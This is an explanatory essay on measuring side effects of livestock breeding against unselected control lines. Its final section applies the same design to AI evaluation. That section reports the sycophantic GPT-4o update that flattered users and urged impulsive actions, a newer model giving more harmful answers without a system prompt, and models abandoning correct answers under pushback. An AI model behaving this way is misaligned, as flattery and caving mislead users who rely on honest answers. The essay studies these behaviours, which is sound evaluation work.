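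Both effects come from breeding, but they point to different parts of the breeding programme. Litter size is a trait of the sow, so a maternal effect would point towards selection for large litters. A direct effect would point more towards selection for lean growth, which changes the piglet's own body. Breeders would also need to know whether to judge a boar by the survival of his own piglets or of his daughters' piglets.

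To separate the effects on growth, the researchers exchanged half of each litter between the groups on the day after birth. Each sow then nursed some piglets from each group. These are the piglets' average daily gains over the first 21 days, from Silalahi, Setiadi and colleagues:

| | Old-group piglets | Modern piglets |
|---|---|---|
| Nursed by old-group sows | 235 g | 232 g |
| Nursed by modern sows | 218 g | 225 g |

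Piglets nursed by modern sows gained 12 grams a day less, averaged over both kinds of piglet. Modern piglets themselves gained a negligible 2 grams a day more, averaged over both kinds of nurse. Doubling these differences gives −24 grams for the maternal effect and +4 for the direct effect. The 2017 analysis estimated the maternal decline at 33 ± 13 grams a day, or 14% of average growth, and found no change in the direct effect. Feed intake and milk composition did not differ between the two kinds of sow, so the modern sows probably produced less milk.

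That explanation requires both groups of sows to have nursed about the same number of piglets. The 2015 paper describes the numbers as similar but reports 7 for old-group sows and 12 for modern ones. Dividing each litter's daily gain by the average piglet's gain gives about 11 piglets in both groups, so the 7 is probably an error. Staff also tended to move heavier piglets, but the average birth weights of the piglets nursed by the two groups differed by no more than 13 grams.

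Fostering can't separate the sow's contribution to stillbirths or most first-day deaths from the piglet's, because it began after those deaths. Fostered piglets had also spent their whole gestation inside their birth mothers, so any lasting effect of the womb is counted as the piglet's, and the maternal effect that the researchers measured is an effect of nursing.

A different mating plan could separate the causes of stillbirth, because a litter's father affects the piglets' genes but not the womb. *Evaluation of direct and maternal responses in reproduction traits* describes such an experiment on survival after birth. The researchers bred 567 young sows from Landrace boars with either high or average predicted maternal merit for piglet survival. They then mated the sows to Large White boars with either high or average direct merit, in all four combinations, and recorded data on 22,483 piglets.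 In the French experiment, mating sows from both the 1977 and 1998 groups to boars from each group would have separated the effects of the piglets' genes from those of the womb.

The first French litters came close to such a test, since all the mothers were modern and only the fathers differed. But 63 litters are too few to measure a modest change in stillbirths, and the semen was frozen for one group and fresh for the other.

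### Sows' working lives, behaviour and stress

The modern sows had shorter productive lives, averaging 261 days compared with 354 in the old group. The estimated genetic change is −8.9 ± 3.9 days a year, or about six months in all. But the modern sows came back into heat sooner after weaning, in 4.4 days instead of 5.6, so not every aspect of their fertility had declined.

Canario, Bidanel and Rydhmer also filmed 23 old-group and 21 modern sows for the first six hours of farrowing. The differences depended on whether it was a sow's first or second litter:

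| | Old group | Modern group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, second litter | 19 min | 5 min | 0.004 |
| Rooting at the floor, second litter | 11 min | 2 min | 0.001 |
| Watching piglets, first litter | 38 min | 18 min | 0.003 |
| Watching piglets, second litter | 10 min | 13 min | 0.37 |
| Responding to a piglet's touch, second litter | 48% | 64% | 0.01 |
| Lying on one side, second litter | 314 min | 310 min | 0.80 |

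The researchers read the results as a sign of reduced welfare in modern sows, which may have been exhausted by a harder birth. But inactivity can also help piglets, because a sow that stays down is less likely to crush them, and lying on her side lets them reach her udder. Sows root to build a nest before farrowing, but some researchers regard rooting during the birth as restlessness. The result for watching piglets comes from only 14 sows with first litters and disappeared in second litters. There is reasonable evidence that modern sows behave differently, but it doesn't show that they have become worse mothers.

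Stress hormones are similarly hard to interpret. Foury, Tribout and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of genetic trends from 1977 to 2000 for stress-responsive systems*, measured cortisol and adrenaline-like hormones in the urine of Large White and French Landrace pigs. For the Landrace, they used semen from boars of 1977 and of 1999 to 2000. Both breeds became leaner, but the hormones declined only in the Large White.

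Foury and colleagues attribute the decline to selection for leanness, because Large White pigs with less cortisol tended to have leaner carcasses. The Landrace result weighs against a general rule, because that breed became leaner without a detectable change in the hormones. Lower levels could mean that the pigs were calmer or that they were less able to respond to stress.

### What 17 boars can represent

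The sample of boars limits the accuracy of the estimates. If the boars were random draws from their generations, the average of the 17 older boars would typically differ from the true 1977 average by 1/√17, or 0.24, additive standard deviations. With the 23 recent boars included, the typical error in the estimated genetic change is 0.32 standard deviations. Raising more offspring from the same boars would not reduce this error.

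Only some of the published standard errors account for this problem. The growth studies used a model that included how the pigs were related. The 2015 analysis of litter size treated the sows as independent, although the 74 old-group sows were daughters of only 17 boars, so its standard error is probably too small.

Other estimates for the same breed suggest that the results depend on the choice of boars and the test conditions. Tribout and colleagues compare their 2004 results with a parallel frozen-semen experiment that used recent boars born in 1999 and 2000. In that experiment, growth improved by 9.1 grams a day per year at a test station but by only 3.3 on farms. The pH in one ham muscle fell by 0.26, compared with 0.16 in the 2004 results. An analysis of breeding records for 1977 to 1990 had found that growth improved by only 0.76 grams a day per year.

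Some of the old boars may also have been unusual in that their semen survived freezing. Boar sperm generally tolerates freezing poorly, and *Genome-Wide Association and Meta-Analysis Identify Candidate Genes for Sperm Freezability* (2026) links differences in tolerance among boars to particular genes. If those genes also affect fertility, an archive of usable semen would misrepresent how fertile pigs were at the time.

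Freezing can affect the comparison even when the boars are typical, because thawed semen gives smaller litters. The old-group sows came from thawed semen and the modern ones from fresh, so their early lives may have differed. The growing pigs were one generation further from this problem. In the farrowing study, both groups' first litters came from frozen semen and their second litters from fresh. Canario and colleagues suggest that freezing masked a difference in litter size between the groups in the first litters.

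### Old genes in half dose

Doubling assumes that half the old genes have half the effect, which is false for a recessive variant because it harms only animals with two copies. Suppose such a variant was absent in 1977 and had reached a frequency of 40% by 1998. It would then harm 0.4², or 16%, of modern pigs. No daughter of a 1977 boar could have two copies, so the groups would differ by 16 percentage points, and doubling would give 32, twice the true change. In the next generation, 4% of the old group would have two copies, so the groups would differ by 12 points and doubling would give 24.

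The old group may also have benefited from hybrid vigour, which tends to improve fertility and survival, the traits in which modern pigs did worse. Its 1977 fathers and modern mothers were separated by about 11 generations of selection, so they were probably less closely related than the modern group's parents. Some of the apparent harm from selection could therefore be a benefit of crossing, which the researchers then doubled.

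A second cross to the 1977 boars would reduce the problem. Three quarters of the offspring's genes would then be old, and the researchers would multiply the difference by 4/3 instead of 2. After a third cross, the multiplier would be 8/7. But each cross takes another generation and uses more of the semen. Frozen embryos, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization lists as another way to conserve a breed, would carry old genes from both parents without repeated crosses.

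### A tank or a herd

Unlike a living control strain, stored semen doesn't drift genetically. If INRA had instead kept a pedigreed herd of 15 boars and 80 sows since 1977, its effective population size would be 75 by James's formula. In 11 generations, the herd would typically have drifted by 0.38 additive standard deviations, and after 50 generations the drift would reach 0.8. The sampling error from using 17 boars stays at 0.24 however long the semen is stored. The herd would also have started with its own sampling error, and its pigs could have adapted to the station.

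A semen tank also costs far less to maintain than a herd, but more of the expense comes later. Researchers must breed animals before they can measure anything, and they need about four times as many to make up for the half dose. INRA used its semen in 1999 and was still recording farrowings in 2004. A living strain is better for repeated experiments, especially small ones that require pure old animals. Semen suits an occasional large experiment, or a baseline that researchers may not need for decades.

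Smith, in *Genetic aspects of conservation in farm livestock*, recommends storing small samples of many stocks. That is sensible for preserving genetic diversity, but semen from many boars of one stock makes a better baseline. Tribout and colleagues point out that the French experiment can't show when a trait changed because it compares only two dates. The average gain of 0.12 piglets a year probably understates progress in the 1990s, because strong selection for litter size began only halfway through the period.

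Researchers can also read an archive's DNA directly, without breeding from it. Boitard, Liaubet and colleagues (2023), in *Whole-genome sequencing of cryopreserved resources from French Large White pigs*, sequenced stored material from two dates. They found strong signs of selection. Some were shared by the lines that breeders use as mothers and as fathers of commercial pigs, and others differed between those lines. Sequencing avoids the problem that offspring of archived semen get only half their genes from the archive, but it can't show how many piglets a 1977 sow would have lost.

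## Which costs were foreseen and what the comparisons added

A control strain or a store of old semen helps establish what caused a harm, but only documents from the time, such as breeding papers, conference talks and plans for experiments, can show whether anyone expected it. For example, French researchers traced a rise in stillbirths to breeding, but their experiment can't show whether any pig breeder of the 1980s foresaw it.

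Later recollections are weaker evidence. In Canadian Poultry's *Leg Health*, Derek Emmerson, a vice-president at Aviagen, dates the company's focus on leg strength to the 1970s. The records that Kapell and colleagues analysed begin in 1985 for deformed legs and 1990 for tibial dyschondroplasia. Staff may have rejected lame birds for years before anyone kept count, so Emmerson's date could be right, but an outsider can check only the records.

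A forecast must also come before the harm and state which way the trait will change. A paper about chickens that are already lame reports an observation, however early it was published. An experiment's design shows at most what the researchers suspected. For example, Havenstein and colleagues X-rayed their birds' legs, so they evidently thought leg disease might have changed.

The dates differ widely among five harms that researchers have tested against unselected lines:

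| Harm | Early report | Test against an unselected line | Breeders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibial dyschondroplasia in broilers | 1978 | 1994: far more common in modern birds | Aviagen recorded it from 1990 |
| Weaker antibody response in broilers | 1992, in experimental lines | 1994: weaker in modern birds | – |
| Deaths from infection in turkeys | – | 1996: more common in selected birds | – |
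| Slow conception in dairy cows | 1981 | 1988: no clear difference; 1990 and 1992: slower in selected cows | US evaluation from 2003 |
| Swollen udders in dairy cows | – | 1978: more common in selected cows; 1990: no difference | – |

### Leg disease before the 1994 experiment

For *Normal and pathologic skeletal development in broiler and leghorn chickens* (1978), Reiland, Olsson and colleagues raised two lines of broilers beside leghorns, a laying breed. Half the birds of each kind ate a high-energy feed and half a low-energy one. The broilers gained weight almost twice as fast. Dyschondroplasia was common among them and absent in the leghorns, which had no trouble walking. The researchers called the broilers' leg deformities and dyschondroplasia "man made problems" and attributed them to selection for economic traits.

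They therefore attributed the disease to breeding 16 years before Havenstein and colleagues published. But leghorns are not the ancestors of broilers, and the two might have differed in leg disease long before commercial selection for growth. Comparing broilers with the Athens strain largely avoids this problem, because the strain descends from meat chickens of the 1950s. Havenstein and colleagues also measured how much of the disease depended on modern feed.

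Breeders also had a possible remedy by then. Sauveur and Mongin (1978) reported in a review that three generations of selection could eliminate dyschondroplasia. This shows that genes influence the disease, but it doesn't show that selection for growth had made it common.

Three years later, Burton, Sheridan and Howlett (1981), working in Australia, found tibial dyschondroplasia in 14% to 35% of birds in three flocks (*The incidence and importance of tibial dyschondroplasia to the commercial broiler industry*). In one parent line, they estimated a negative genetic correlation between body weight and the disease. By the two-trait breeder's equation, this implied that further selection for weight would reduce the disease. They noted that this conflicted with the usual expectation and suggested that a gene-environment interaction might explain it.

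The usual expectation fit the 1991 broilers better, as almost half of them had dyschondroplasia on modern feed. The Australian forecast concerned a different line, so this doesn't strictly refute it, but it illustrates the risk of predicting decades of change from a correlation within one flock. Such correlations have remained hard to establish. The abstract of *Leg Problems of Modern Broilers as Affected by Incubation Temperature, Fluoride* (Shim, 2010) describes growth as negatively associated with dyschondroplasia in a random-bred population, whereas Riber and Wurtz's review reports more disease among the fastest-growing birds in work by Shim and colleagues.

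### Harms that farmers could not easily have seen

The weak antibody response to sheep blood cells that Qureshi and Havenstein reported in 1994 is a candidate for a harm that a comparison uncovered. Farmers can't see it as they can see lameness, but researchers had already suspected it. A 1991 Virginia Tech thesis, *Imunnoresponsiveness in Japanese quail and chickens*, studied antibody responses in quail and chickens selected for weight, using a randombred line of quail as one baseline. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) cites a 1992 study by Miller and colleagues that found weaker responses in chickens selected for high weight than in those selected for low weight.

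Researchers working with experimental lines had already given Qureshi and Havenstein a reason to look for the difference. Qureshi and Havenstein added the finding that it occurs in commercial birds, and they tested it on old and new feed.

Deaths from infection in turkeys are a better candidate for a cost that comparison revealed. Rauw and colleagues describe work that Nestor and colleagues published in 1996 on turkeys selected for weight at 16 weeks. During a natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease, 11.8% of the selected birds died, compared with 1.6% of a randombred control line. Without the control birds, the deaths would have looked like bad luck. The researchers then infected birds deliberately. The bacterium that causes fowl cholera killed 72.1% of the selected line and 43.6% of the control line, and Newcastle disease virus killed 32.5% of the selected line and 15.8% of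 the control line.

These deaths are more worrying than the small differences in immune indicators between the 1966 and 2003 turkeys. But Nestor and colleagues' birds came from an experimental line selected for weight, and commercial breeders may have protected survival better. Alternatively, the indicators may poorly predict which birds survive an infection.

### Dairy fertility and the timing of measurement

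According to Ma and colleagues, the United States had no national genetic evaluation of daughter pregnancy rate until 2003. Minnesota had kept a herd of unselected Holsteins since 1964. Published studies only partly support the conclusion that nobody noticed a decline in fertility that comparison with this herd could have revealed 40 years earlier.

Geneticists had evidence of a conflict between milk yield and fertility by the early 1980s. Rauw and colleagues list genetic correlations between milk yield and days open, the time from calving to the next conception. In first-lactation cows, the estimates were 0.62 in a 1981 study by Berger and colleagues and 0.37 in a 1983 study by Hansen and colleagues. A positive correlation means that selection for milk tends to delay conception. A 1993 review by Nebel and McGilliard, which Rauw and colleagues also describe, found little or no association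 between yield and fertility in data collected before 1970, and more frequent reports of a conflict after 1975.

Some researchers had also compared selected cows with control lines. In 1988, Legates and Myers reported no significant difference between the groups' trends in days open over 16 years of selection. In 1990, Harrison and colleagues compared just 20 cows after 20 years of selection and found that the selected cows took 66 days after calving to come into heat, while the controls took 43. In 1992, Bonczek and colleagues found that selected Jersey cows took 110 days to conceive and control cows took 99. So there was evidence of harm, though mixed, a decade before the national evaluation.

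Over 40 years, the time Holsteins needed to conceive rose by about 30 days. If the rise was steady, the gap between the Minnesota herd's lines would have been about 7 days after nine years and 15 after twenty. If individual cows vary with a standard deviation of 50 days, researchers would need about 860 cows in each line to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap after nine years, but only about 170 after twenty. The early health-cost study was far too small to detect the nine-year gap, but the later one had enough cows to detect the larger gap.

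On these assumptions, the herd could have provided clear evidence as early as about the mid-1980s that conception was declining, if someone had analysed it directly. Jones and colleagues reported in 1994 that reproductive costs were rising faster in selected cows. By then, the main obstacle to acting on the evidence was that farmers had no national ranking of bulls by their daughters' fertility.

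An archive lets researchers ask new questions later, but it shows nothing until someone measures the animals. After a long wait, traits that weren't recorded are harder to reconstruct. Ma and colleagues could plot pregnancy rates for both Minnesota lines from 1964, presumably because the herd's managers had kept breeding and calving dates. Immune response leaves no such record. Researchers can test it in control cows today, but not in the selected cows of 1980, unless someone stored their genes too. Without those genes, a late comparison can establish the total change and its cause, but not when the change happened.

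### Suspicions that later comparisons did not support

A comparison with unselected animals can also weaken the case that breeding causes a suspected harm. Shanks and colleagues reported in 1978, after six and a half years of selection for milk, that udder oedema (swelling around the udder) was more common in selected cows than in a control line. If selection for milk caused the swelling, further selection should have widened the difference. But Wautlet and colleagues, reporting in 1990 on a 23-year selection experiment, found no significant difference in udder oedema, difficult births or retained placentas between 139 selected and 172 control cows. Rauw and colleagues describe both studies. Samples of this size could miss a modest effect, but a large and growing one is unlikely.

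Comparisons of the Edmonton strains suggest that broilers' fat at a given weight rose until 1978 and then fell. Studies from the early 1980s had found that selecting chickens for weight also made them fatter, so it was reasonable to expect the trend to continue.

Nor did the comparisons support a general weakening of the immune system, since Cheema and colleagues found some defences stronger in modern broilers.

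### The resource allocation explanation

Rauw and colleagues offered one explanation for why so many side effects are harmful. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, and what it uses for growth or milk it can't use to fight disease, repair tissue or reproduce. If breeders keep selecting for production, other functions get too little, and those outside the breeding goal should decline first because breeders aren't selecting for them.

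In 1954, Lerner argued that natural selection adapts animals closely to their environment and favours intermediate values of many traits. Rendel suggested in 1963 that two traits may be correlated because they draw on the same resources. Both can increase if animals gain more resources, but if resources are limited, an increase in one reduces the other. Goddard and Beilharz turned this into a theory in 1977. They proposed that fitness is the product of its components, such as the number of litters and the size of each litter, while the resources needed are the sum of what each component uses.

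Suppose an animal has 12 units of energy to divide between two components of fitness, each component equals the energy it receives, and fitness is their product. The best compromise is an equal split, which gives a fitness of 6 × 6 = 36. If breeders push one component up to 9, only 3 units remain for the other, and fitness falls to 27. But if the selected animal also eats more and has 15 units to divide, one component can reach 9 while the other stays at 6, and fitness rises to 54. The prediction therefore depends on whether selection raises intake as well as production.

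Selection can raise feed intake. Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers force-fed chicks from lines selected for high and low weight. On the first day, chicks from the low-weight line could take 150% more feed than they ate voluntarily, but chicks from the high-weight line couldn't take any more. The high-weight chicks were already eating as much as their guts could hold, so their capacity to process feed, rather than the supply, limited their intake.

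### How much the theory predicted

The basic theory predates the experiments with the 1991 broilers, but Rauw and colleagues used it to explain harms that researchers had already reported, which is easier than predicting new ones. *Increasing Milk Yield and Negative Energy Balance* recounts an early warning from Bauman and Currie, who wrote in 1980 that a cow's body gives pregnancy and milk such priority that other processes may suffer to the point of disease. They described a mechanism and the direction of its effect, but did not predict how much fertility cows would lose through breeding.

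In 1998, Rauw and colleagues predicted that side effects would increase if breeders continued to select only for production, and they saw the problems of broilers as a forerunner of similar ones in other species. The prediction about production-only selection is hard to test because breeders widened their goals beyond production. The later improvement in broilers' legs fits the theory, but it also fits the ordinary breeder's equation, which predicts that a heritable disease will decline if breeders select against it.

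Leg disease fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. Rauw and colleagues suggest that higher-energy feed may prevent side effects by giving the animal more energy to use. In the 1991 experiment, however, richer feed almost doubled dyschondroplasia in modern birds. A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that growing cartilage lacks blood supply or time rather than energy. But if any shortage can count as the limiting resource, and researchers identify it only after finding the harm, the theory can explain almost any result.

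In *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?*, Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021) made the strongest attempt to test the energy version. They reasoned that selection for production should reduce the energy an animal spends maintaining its body, which should harm its health or later reproduction. They estimated maintenance mainly from resting metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses when it is not active or digesting food.

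Of 21 comparisons between animals that differed in growth, 10 found no difference in maintenance. Poultry fitted the theory best, since the faster-growing birds had lower maintenance in two thirds of cases. All four pig studies found the reverse. None of the six studies of females that differed in milk, egg or litter production found lower maintenance in the more productive animals, and most found it higher. The more productive females apparently had a larger metabolism that used more energy, rather than taking energy from maintenance.

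The second prediction was also poorly supported. When breeders selected for feed efficiency, animals usually put fewer resources into maintenance, but this did not consistently harm survival or reproduction. Eight cases that examined immune responses or related measures showed no clear link between these measures and maintenance. In *Feed efficiency and resource allocation trade-offs*, Douhard, Rupp and Gilbert (2022) added a case study of sheep infected with parasites and again judged the evidence for the theory weak.

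These surveys cast doubt on whether a shortage of energy explains the side effects of selection, not on whether the side effects exist. They are limited as tests of the theory because researchers measured maintenance inconsistently, and resting metabolism may not show how well an animal repairs tissue or fights infection. All the growth and reproduction studies in the 2021 survey also gave the animals unlimited rich feed. The theory most clearly predicts a conflict when feed is scarce or an animal faces disease or heat, and those conditions were largely missing.

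Evidence from harsher conditions supports the theory more strongly. *Why breed disease-resilient livestock, and how?* reports nine estimates of the genetic correlation between production and resilience to heat, eight of them unfavourable. But a large body also has trouble losing heat for reasons unrelated to how it allocates energy.

Rauw, Baumgard and Dekkers (2025), in *Feed efficiency and metabolic flexibility in livestock*, qualify Rauw's earlier argument. They still expect trouble when animals produce more while eating less and carrying smaller reserves, but accept that selection for efficiency need not always cause a conflict. *Genetics of energy allocation to growth in Angus cattle* estimates the share of energy that each animal directs towards growth, to make the theory easier to test. If this share predicted later disease better than growth rate alone, that would support the theory,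 and simple genetic correlations couldn't explain the result.

### How breeding goals widened

US dairy evaluations covered only milk and fat until 1977, when bull evaluations added protein, according to Ma and colleagues. Type, the cow's physical build, followed in 1978. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the national evaluations, dates the first broad change to 1994. Its *Impact on U.S. Dairy* reports that breeders then gained measures of productive life and somatic cell score, followed by fertility and calving traits in the early 2000s. Measures of resistance to particular diseases came later.

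Pregnancy rates in US Holsteins fell from 1960 to 2000. CDCB reports that the decline slowed from 1994, when breeders became able to select for a longer productive life, and began to reverse once they could select for pregnancy rate directly. The timing supports the idea that selection helped, since a cow that fails to conceive usually leaves the herd early. But farms may also have changed how they managed insemination, and a national trend can't separate the two causes. Comparing modern cows with the Minnesota control line under the same management could help, because a narrowing gap in pregnancy rates would suggest that breeding was responsible.

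Breeding goals in the Netherlands changed at about the same time. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch source of teaching material, the fertility problems became apparent around 2000, and breeders then gave more weight to health and reproduction. Rauw and colleagues had described the evidence for such problems two years earlier, so "apparent" probably means apparent to the industry rather than to researchers.

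Broiler companies added leg traits to their breeding goals earlier. By 1990, Aviagen's records also covered hock burn, a skin injury on the leg. Siegel and colleagues write that a modern programme may consider 50 or more traits. But selecting for more traits doesn't guarantee healthier animals. After French pig breeders added litter size to their goals in the late 1980s, stillbirths rose.

Once breeders select on a health trait, it also becomes weaker evidence about health in general. Suppose 30% of birds develop a leg disease, but the company's test detects it in only 24% of birds because the other 6% develop it later. Selection might reduce the detected cases to 3% and leave the later cases unchanged. The company would record an eightfold improvement, while the true rate fell only from 30% to 9%. The test results would still be evidence that selection had reduced the cases the test can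 detect, but they would exaggerate the overall improvement in the birds' legs.

To check for this, researchers need a held-out measure, meaning a trait or test that breeders have never used to choose animals. Femoral head necrosis partly served this purpose in Cobb's lines, because breeders did not select against it until the sixth year. It barely changed while the other four leg traits improved, so judging the birds by those four alone would have made their legs seem healthier than they were.

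The same problem affects the cell scores at Morris, where modern cows did better than the control line. Breeders had been able to select for lower scores since 1994, so the result partly reflects their success. Modern cows did worse on the number of bacteria in an infected udder, which was not a standard breeding trait.

Wider breeding goals also change what a comparison with an old strain can show. Today's broilers carry whatever damage selection for growth did, minus what breeders have since corrected, so comparing them with the 1957 strain measures only the net effect. To measure the original damage, researchers could compare the legs of Edmonton's 1957 and 1978 strains, because the 1978 birds predate Aviagen's records of dyschondroplasia by 12 years.

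## Earlier models as baselines in AI evaluation

An old AI model is much easier to keep than an old strain of chicken. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. Training changes the weights, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A checkpoint from 2022 still has the same weights, so evaluators can run it beside a new model and measure how the two differ.

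Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but often doesn't answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company usually fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal responses, then has the model write its own. The company uses reward signals to score these for qualities such as correctness and whether users like them, and trains the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

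In the livestock design, a model's weights correspond to an animal's genes, training to breeding, and an earlier checkpoint to the control strain. Feed and housing correspond to everything around the weights, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation), the tools the model can use, and the scaffold (software that lets the model work as an agent by carrying out its actions and returning the results). AI researchers already compare checkpoints, but treating prompts and scaffolds like feed is an inference from the animal experiments.

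### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An evaluator needs both a held-out baseline and a held-out measure. The baseline is a checkpoint from before the training under study. The measure, as in breeding, is one that developers have never used for training or for choosing between versions. OpenAI lacked a suitable measure when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

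OpenAI therefore had a good baseline before the launch, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Its tests of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in a small trial liked it. Researchers can learn about a trait from a stored model, as from the Minnesota herd, only if they measure that trait.

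Another weakness of the trial was that it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used for a new reward signal in training. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, even if it wins that approval by flattery, just as selected birds do well on the leg test used to select them. OpenAI acknowledges that the trials lacked the right signals, but the overlap between reward and test is an inference from its description of both.

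OpenAI also suspects an interaction between changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the flattery. A factorial experiment could test this by post-training a separate model for each of the eight combinations of the three changes, from the earlier version with none of them to the released version with all three. OpenAI's account reports no such experiment. The company does promise to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

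### Harmful answers with and without a system prompt

It is much cheaper to cross two existing models with two prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 supplies the four numbers needed for the formula that divided the broilers' growth between genes and feed. The company sent its models harmful requests in seven languages, with and without the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. These are the shares of responses that Anthropic's grading did not count as harmless:

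| | No system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

The division, in percentage points, is:

new model alone = 5.33 − 3.06 = +2.27
system prompt alone = 0.46 − 3.06 = −2.60
interaction = 0.47 − 5.33 − 0.46 + 3.06 = −2.26

These add up to a fall of 2.59 points. Without the prompt, the newer model gave harmful responses 1.7 times as often as the older one, but with the prompt the difference disappeared. Leg disease in the 1991 broilers also depended on a combination of causes, although modern feed made that harm worse, while the prompt removes this one. A test on claude.ai alone would have missed the decline, which matters to businesses that build products on the model without adding safety instructions.

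The grading is strict. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail, in some cases while discouraging drug use. The division is also less clean than in the broiler experiment. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with a nearly final version of its prompt but doesn't specify which prompt Fable 5 had. If the prompts differed, the second column reflects changes in both the model and the prompt.

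Developers can also make a test less reliable by using it to improve the prompt. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without the prompt and 94% with it. Before launch, Anthropic revised the prompt to correct weaknesses its experts had found in this area. The revision benefits users, but if it relied on the same test conversations, the test is no longer held out and the 94% could be too high.

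### A scaffold that reverses the ranking

The scaffold can matter more than the model. In *CORE-Bench Hard*, an AI agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper, has to install and run it, and then answers questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, lists scores for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus in two scaffolds. *CORE-Agent* gives results for the team's own scaffold, and *Claude Code* gives them for one built on Anthropic's coding agent. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks out of 45:

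| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 |

Upgrading either the model or the scaffold alone lost four tasks, but upgrading both gained 12. The interaction is therefore 20 tasks, which is larger than the whole improvement. Whichever upgrade came first would be credited with −4 tasks and the other with +16. Averaging the two orders credits each with +6, which doesn't match the effect of either upgrade in either order.

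Each combination ran only once. If the tasks are treated as independent, each loss of four has a standard error of nearly five, so neither change alone had a detectable effect. The interaction has a standard error of about six and is unlikely to be due to chance. The team also corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95.5%. The leaderboard shows no corrections for the other three combinations, so the uncorrected scores are fairer for comparing the four.

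Other models on the same benchmark show much less interaction between model and scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 13 tasks in CORE-Agent and 21 in Claude Code, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 17 and 28. Switching to Claude Code therefore added eight tasks for the older model and 11 for the newer one. The interaction is the difference of three, out of 15 tasks gained in total, which is well within chance. When scaffolds were compared by the length of task a model could complete, even Opus 4.5 did not benefit from a specialised one. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that neither coding agent outperformed METR's default scaffolds, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

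*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* says the leaderboard was intended to compare models on the same benchmark, in the same environment and with the same scaffold. When tested only with CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 looked no better than its predecessor. The livestock experiments suggest testing both models in both scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Claude Code.

### Which stage of training adds flattery

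Researchers noticed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Perez and colleagues (2022) showed that dialogue models echo a user's stated views. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy across commercial assistants and showed that people often prefer a well-written flattering response to an accurate one. Preference models, which developers train to predict human choices, often score the flattering response higher too. Many researchers concluded that preference training, which rewards the responses people prefer, was the main cause.

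That mechanism is plausible, like the one by which selection for growth could damage legs, but it doesn't establish how much of the flattery comes from this stage. To measure that, researchers need a checkpoint from before the stage. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in 2023, used such a baseline for another trait. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model was well calibrated, so answers it gave an 80% probability, for example, were right about 80% of the time. Post-training made the calibration worse, which a breeder would call a correlated response.

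Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made the comparison for sycophancy. They used three models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In one test, the model answered a mathematical or medical question and the user then argued against the answer. The score is how often the model abandoned a correct answer. In another, the user described their beliefs and asked the model to choose between two positions. The last test scored open-ended advice for validating the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's assumptions. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

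| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
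| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Flattering advice increased by 27 to 35 points during fine-tuning and then hardly changed. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly arises in pretraining and fine-tuning, and that developers' choice of training examples may contribute more to it than users' preferences do.

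The result for advice supports this well. The result for opinions is less clear, because a model that chose between the two positions at random would score about 50%. Yang and colleagues note that every fine-tuned model already had at least 85% of the final model's score, but fine-tuned OLMo 3 had 68% of the final model's points above 50. More than half of OLMo 3's rise from the base model came in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. That stage doesn't directly reward agreement, so the rise may be another correlated response.

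The order of training also matters, as it did in dividing growth between genes and feed. Fine-tuning always came before preference training in these models, so if either stage alone could have produced the flattery, researchers would attribute it to fine-tuning. They could check whether preference training alone produces flattery by applying it to a base model without fine-tuning, though that model might respond too poorly to test.

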